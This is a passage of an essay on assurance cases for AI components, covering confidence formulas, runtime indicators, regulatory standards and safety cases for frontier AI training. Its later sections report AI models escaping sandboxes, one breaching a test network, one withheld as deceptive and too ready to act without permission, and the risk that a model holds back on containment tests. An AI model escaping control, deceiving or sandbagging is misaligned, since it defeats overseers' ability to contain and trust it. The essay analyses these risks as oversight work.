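A more serious problem is that the counting formula's belief value, $b$, is roughly the share of files that the classifier blocked, not the probability that the subclaim is true. For the sampling test, the formula gives $b = 0.9938$, $d = 0.0060$ and $u = 0.0002$, which looks like near-certainty. If the subclaim had been "blocks at least 99.9%", the same test would have refuted it, but the formula would still have returned a belief of 0.9938.

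Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, apply the formula in this way to a traffic cone detector. The detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gave a belief of 0.9558 in a claim about the model's performance. They saw that the calculated uncertainty of 0.0008 left out doubts about the data set, so they added more uncertainty by judgement. This is sensible, but it means the precise part of the calculation covers the smaller source of doubt.

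Deciding whether pieces of evidence are independent also takes judgement. If two teams each test the classifier on 1,000 files, the rule for independent sources cuts the uncertainty from about 0.002 to 0.001. If both teams used the same 1,000 files, the second test adds hardly anything. Herd, Kelly and colleagues provide a different rule for dependent sources, but someone has to notice the dependence and choose that rule.

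In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposed methods for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments. They found that supporters usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment or a historical study. They also constructed cases in which the methods gave implausible answers. The 2026 work makes its inferences more explicit than many earlier methods did, but its worked examples still don't show that people who use the numbers make better decisions.

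### Updating confidence in use

Whoever writes a case before release can't know what the system will meet later, so Herd and Heinemann attach safety performance indicators to the claims. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold counts against the claim. For the cone detector, they measure how many nearby cones it misses in each frame of a simulated drive.

With ordinary counting, a single violation after 10,000 good observations would lower confidence by about 0.0001. Herd and Heinemann consider that response too slow for safety. Under their rule, windows without violations gradually raise confidence, while a violation immediately moves some of the belief to disbelief. They acknowledge that this deliberately departs from standard probability. The result is more like an alarm level than an estimate, which may be what an operator needs.

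The simulator has the position of every cone, so it can count each one the cone detector misses. When the mail gateway misses a piece of malware, the miss goes unrecorded until someone notices the damage. A successful attacker would therefore produce a long series of windows with no recorded violations, and the owner's confidence would rise throughout.

She needs indicators that don't require knowing immediately which attachments are malicious. One is the share of attachments that score just below the blocking threshold, which might rise while an attacker is experimenting. Another is the number of last month's attachments that look malicious when rescanned with this month's release. Both can miss an attack, and the second comes a month late, but neither relies on taking a lack of reported attacks as a sign of success.

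### Who reviews the case

The developer of a system usually reviews the assurance case first, and a certification authority then decides whether to accept it. Yu and colleagues cite air traffic control, where one safety case may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers typically know less about the system than its developers, and they may have to find the argument in the documents before they can criticise it, so some check the presentation and barely examine the reasoning.

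Yu and colleagues tried using language models to help review assurance cases. They turned established review criteria into formal rules, wrote prompts from those rules, and had four models review cases from healthcare, cars and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1; GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash did less well. The models found real problems, but they also invented some and gave advice too general to act on. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still have to refine the reviews.

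All four models are old, and newer ones may do better. The study's measures would also need to change, because reviews are scored on how coherent, useful and informative they are, and a review can do well on all three while missing the one flaw that matters. A harder test would use assurance cases for systems that later failed, with the outcome hidden from the reviewer. It would be worth running on human reviewers as well.

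A model that reviews a case about its own family of models adds another shared assumption. METR's investigators had this problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts from the Hugging Face breach.

### What rule-makers accept

Rule-makers have started to say what evidence they want for learned components, but they want quite different things.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed "learning assurance", a set of objectives for the data, training and verification of a model. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* describes EASA's concept paper as the agency's first usable guidance for Level 1 applications, in which the AI assists a human. A later edition added Level 2, in which humans and AI work as a team. In the ForMuLA study, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace examined how formal methods could help meet these objectives. Their example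 was a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing, and the properties they considered included monotonicity and stability under small input changes. Because a bearing wears in one direction, a useful specification is much easier to write for it than for malware.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, and Yu and colleagues list it among the industry standards that promote assurance cases. Carmakers who follow it have to argue that the AI component is safe in its setting, so a reviewer can challenge the reasoning as well as the test results.

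ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard for the security of AI systems, is more relevant to the gateway's problem. It lists baseline practices from design to disposal, such as publishing hashes of model components and testing security before release. Its practices also include treating a major update as a new version and testing it again, which is the right way to handle retraining. But a vendor could follow every practice and still ship a classifier that a determined attacker can quickly evade. Compliance therefore supports the subclaims about approved weights and clean data much better than those about performance.

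The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, illustrate the mismatch between older assurance methods and machine-learned components. At the higher assurance levels, a developer must give evaluators the implementation in the form its own staff use, so that they can trace the design into the code. Handing over a file of weights may satisfy the wording, but evaluators can't trace "detects malware" into 1.5 million numbers. They can still read the feature code and the blocking program, and a proof about the network could provide some of the assurance that reading the weights can't.

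### Safety cases for frontier models

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. It suggested safety cases as one way to do so. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) observe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the debate is still young.

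A safety case applies to a given context, but a general-purpose model may be used in almost any context. Lee and colleagues see a further difficulty in that developers discover many of a model's abilities after training, whereas engineers decide what an aircraft should do before they build it. Where no accepted standard of correct behaviour exists, developers often rely on comparisons such as "no more dangerous than the model already in use". Such a claim is only as strong as the safety case for the older model, which may not exist.

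Another common argument is that a model needs no safeguard against a harmful action because it is unable to carry it out. The evidence is the model's failed attempts, and this evidence goes out of date as newer models are released. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to breach AISI's Zero Energy network. A case citing that failure would have been correct about Sol but would have provided no information about GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded every time.

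On 28 September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and another escape that month, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of the finished model, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes.

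The procedure includes a search for defeaters. According to 卜's report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, someone from another team must write a dissent report, looking for flaws in the case and independently estimating the risk. The training team must answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument. A new finding that might invalidate the case, such as a security hole, triggers a plan to pause all affected runs.

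These are good rules, and the last one addresses the failure of June 2026, when staff let a flagged test continue. But the dissenter and the people with vetoes all work for the company that wants the model, so the auditors' independence matters a great deal. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, isn't sure the proposal would be enough, but thinks implementing it fully would put the industry far ahead of where it is now.

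An assurance case for a training run would need at least four claims, of which the claim that monitoring will catch an escape has the most direct support. The September escape, which nobody had arranged, is better evidence for it than OpenAI's replay of the July incident. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitors flagged the September escape within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. Both accounts come from OpenAI, and an escape that the monitors missed would not appear in either.

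The claim that sandboxes will contain the model has two counterexamples from one summer and autumn. OpenAI has since cut its training clusters off from the internet and has its strongest models try to break out, according to its November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk*. This is a real improvement, and the tests at least get stronger as the models do. But if a model deliberately held back, its failure to break out would be weak evidence that the sandbox could contain it.

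The claim that the model will keep to its assigned task has little support. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor and too ready to act without permission, so the tests can detect some misalignment. OpenAI also wrote in November that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. An assurance case that depends on this claim would therefore fail by OpenAI's own account.

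The remaining claim is that managers will stop a run when they should. OpenAI has paused training and given up a planned release, both somewhat to its own disadvantage, but these decisions followed incidents and bad test results that were hard to ignore. A veto based on a dissent report, before anything has gone wrong, would be a harder test.

By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, and it described four layers of protection, each meant to help if another fails. This is the gateway owner's argument for two barriers, and it needs the same check. In July, several protections that looked separate on a diagram failed through one shared package store.
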